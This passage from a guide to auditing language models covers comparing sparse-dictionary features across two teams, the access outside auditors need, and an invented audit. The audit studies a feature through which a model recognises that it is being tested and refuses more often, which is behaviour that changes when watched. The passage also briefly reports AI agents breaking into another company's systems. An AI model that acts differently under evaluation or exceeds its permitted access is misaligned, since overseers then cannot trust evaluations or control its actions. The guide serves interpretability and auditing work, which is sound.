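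If A and B have different coordinates, the teams next compare their alignment matrices. Each team fits its own map between the models and tests it on new text. If the two maps send the same feature direction to very different places, a failed attempt to steer the other model is weak evidence that the feature is exclusive. The teams don't need to align their two sets of dictionaries for model B, since they trained both on the same coordinates.

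Auditors need the dictionaries themselves, including the encoder weights, activation thresholds and decoder directions. A reference to "feature 4,102" is useless without them. For this reason, Wu and Che never compare feature numbers between their two atlases. With both dictionaries, Team 2 can run Team 1's feature on its own activations and see whether a disagreement comes from the dictionary or the data.

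Failed matches belong in the exchange too. If Team 1 searches for 40 features, finds 25 and sends only those, Team 2 would calculate a return rate of 100 per cent instead of 63. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) is a useful precedent because it accounts for all 504 inputs attempted in each of two comparisons and keeps failed searches in the overall summaries.

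Each record should also carry a fixed identifier. Noël once compared results from two amounts of text. Both sets of results were supposed to cover the same 240 features, but they shared only 7, and the difference between the feature samples looked like an effect of the amount of text. Noël's software now blocks such a comparison if the sets share less than 80 per cent of their features.

*Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* distinguishes three checks that a second team could make. The team can recalculate the statistics from the saved measurements, verify that the saved interventions carry out the stated comparison, and rerun the model to see whether it produces the same outputs. Passing one check doesn't guarantee passing the others, and the third requires access to the model.

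### Access for outside auditors

Auditors need a model's activations to use a sparse dictionary, but an ordinary commercial interface returns only text. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. Black-box access lets evaluators send prompts and read outputs. Grey-box access adds features such as token probabilities, some internal activations and fine-tuning on chosen data. White-box access adds full activations and gradients, and lets evaluators change the model's internal states.

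The names for levels of access are not standard. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box access" to mean access to the logs, system prompts and other records of a deployed system, but not to the model's internals. An agreement to provide "grey-box access" might therefore not include any activations. Instead of requesting a level of access by name, auditors should ask to read activations at a named layer on text they choose, and to add or remove vectors at that layer.

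Neither operation requires a copy of the weights. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's servers and, as an alternative, on-site evaluations. The developer could also compute the activations and send them to the auditors, which would be enough for training dictionaries. But then both teams would depend on the developer, and if it sent activations from the wrong model, they might agree perfectly on a false result.

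In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) used small classifiers to simulate a related problem, in which a developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the final prediction detected this no better than by guessing (AUROC 0.5). Seeing the raw score and all the hidden layers raised the average AUROC to about 0.7, but detection was still far from certain. Teams could check supplied activations more directly if each were allowed to run a random sample of the inputs itself.

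The same study suggests that access to one hidden layer can greatly reduce the amount of labelled data needed. Classifiers trained to detect language models' lies reached an AUROC of 0.92 with 100 labelled replies and one layer, compared with 0.90 with 3,000 replies and no activations. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. This supports asking for one layer if a developer refuses to open all of them. It is weaker evidence for dictionary comparisons, because Goyal and colleagues tested classifiers trained on one known kind of lie. On other kinds, the average AUROC fell to 0.67 even with full access and the most data.

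Outside auditors seldom get this much access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes grey- and white-box access as highly limited and says that third-party access still depends on the developer's discretion. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. According to Charnock and colleagues, the code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week.

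Jiralerspong and Bricken needed a day to train each crosscoder. At that rate, training five seeds for the real comparison and five for a null would take ten days on one graphics card, before any features were tested. With several cards, a team could finish in a week if it had prepared its inputs and rules beforehand.

Goyal and colleagues describe the access given to outside investigators after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Three researchers conducted the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. Under those terms, they could not have collected the activations needed for the dictionary comparison.

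### An invented audit from start to finish

The following audit is hypothetical, including its models, numbers and pass marks. Model A is a public chat model, and model B is a rival developer's unreleased one. Both have 4,096-dimensional activations. Two teams are allowed to read and change the activations at each model's middle layer.

Before training, the teams agree on the text, layer, settings and test prompts. They also agree that a run supports an exclusive label if it contains a feature that meets three conditions: its direction in B has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the candidate's, its strengths correlate with the candidate's at 0.7 or more on common text, and its relative decoder norm is at least 0.9 in favour of B. Each team then trains five BatchTopK crosscoders, Team 1 with seeds 1 to 5 and Team 2 with seeds 6 to 10.

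In Team 1's first run, the crosscoder labels one candidate feature as exclusive to B. The feature is active when a request shows signs of being a test, such as placeholder names or an implausibly neat scenario. Behavioural tests show that B refuses harmful requests more often when these signs are present. The feature could explain why, so the teams test it on the other nine runs, since the run that produced the candidate can't also be used to confirm it.

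The auditors first check their procedures. On average, 64 per cent of features reappear when a team retrains its dictionary with a different seed, and 63 per cent reappear in another team's dictionary, so the seed explains nearly all the disagreement between the teams' dictionaries.

For the null comparison, they pair model B's activations with an altered copy. The copy has rotated coordinates and 300 feature directions shortened to 30 to 50 per cent of their original length, but it still contains every concept, so any label that marks a feature as exclusive is false. Each team trains five crosscoders on this pair too. Two labels meet the agreed return rule in the null comparison, against 25 in the real one. The null rate is therefore 2 in 25, or 8 per cent, which is below the agreed limit of 10 per cent. This estimate is reliable only to the extent that the null pair resembles the real pair.

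The remaining tests concern the candidate itself. Here are two ways they could turn out:

| Test | Agreed requirement | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that contain the feature under any label | report only | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Runs that also label it exclusive to B | at least 7 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Overlap of the concept subspaces in A and B | at most 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.52 |
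| Change in B's refusals when the feature is removed | fall of at least 10 points | −18 points | −17 points |
| Change in A's refusals when the translated direction is added | less than 5 points either way | +1 point | +14 points |

Interpreting the overlap requires reference values. Unrelated concepts in the two models have an overlap of 0.06, while the concept of French text, which both models certainly represent, has an overlap of 0.65. The interventions also have controls. Removing a random direction changes B's refusals by 1 point, and mapping the direction for French text from B to A makes A answer in French, so the map can transfer at least one shared concept.

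In the first outcome, the label stands. Team 1's other four runs all support it, and so do four of Team 2's five. Nine runs still leave room for doubt, since the 95 per cent lower confidence bound on the true rate is 0.57. The results justify this sentence in the audit report:

"Two teams did nine further runs at the middle layer and labelled this feature exclusive to model B in eight of them. Removing the feature lowered B's refusal rate on test-like requests by 18 percentage points. Its translated direction had no appreciable effect in model A."

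They don't justify saying that B's developer intended the behaviour, or that A cannot recognise a test, since A might do so at another layer.

In the second outcome, the feature returns just as often, but its label doesn't. Six of the nine further runs label it shared, two label it exclusive to B, and one lacks it. The overlap is close to that of a concept known to be shared, and the translated direction raises A's refusals. The audit report can say:

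"One run labelled this feature exclusive to model B, but six of nine further runs labelled it shared. Its direction also increased refusals in model A. The evidence therefore does not support an exclusive label."

The teams should keep the feature even though they discard the label. Removing the feature from B still lowers its refusals by 17 points, so B's caution on these prompts depends partly on signs that someone is testing it. A regulator may care more about that dependence than about whether A also has the feature.

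If all four of Team 1's remaining runs supported the label and none of Team 2's five did, the total would be four of nine and the label would fail the agreed rule. But chance would rarely produce such a clear split between the teams (p = 0.008), so each team should retrain using the other's code. Until they find the cause of the split, the report should call the label unresolved.
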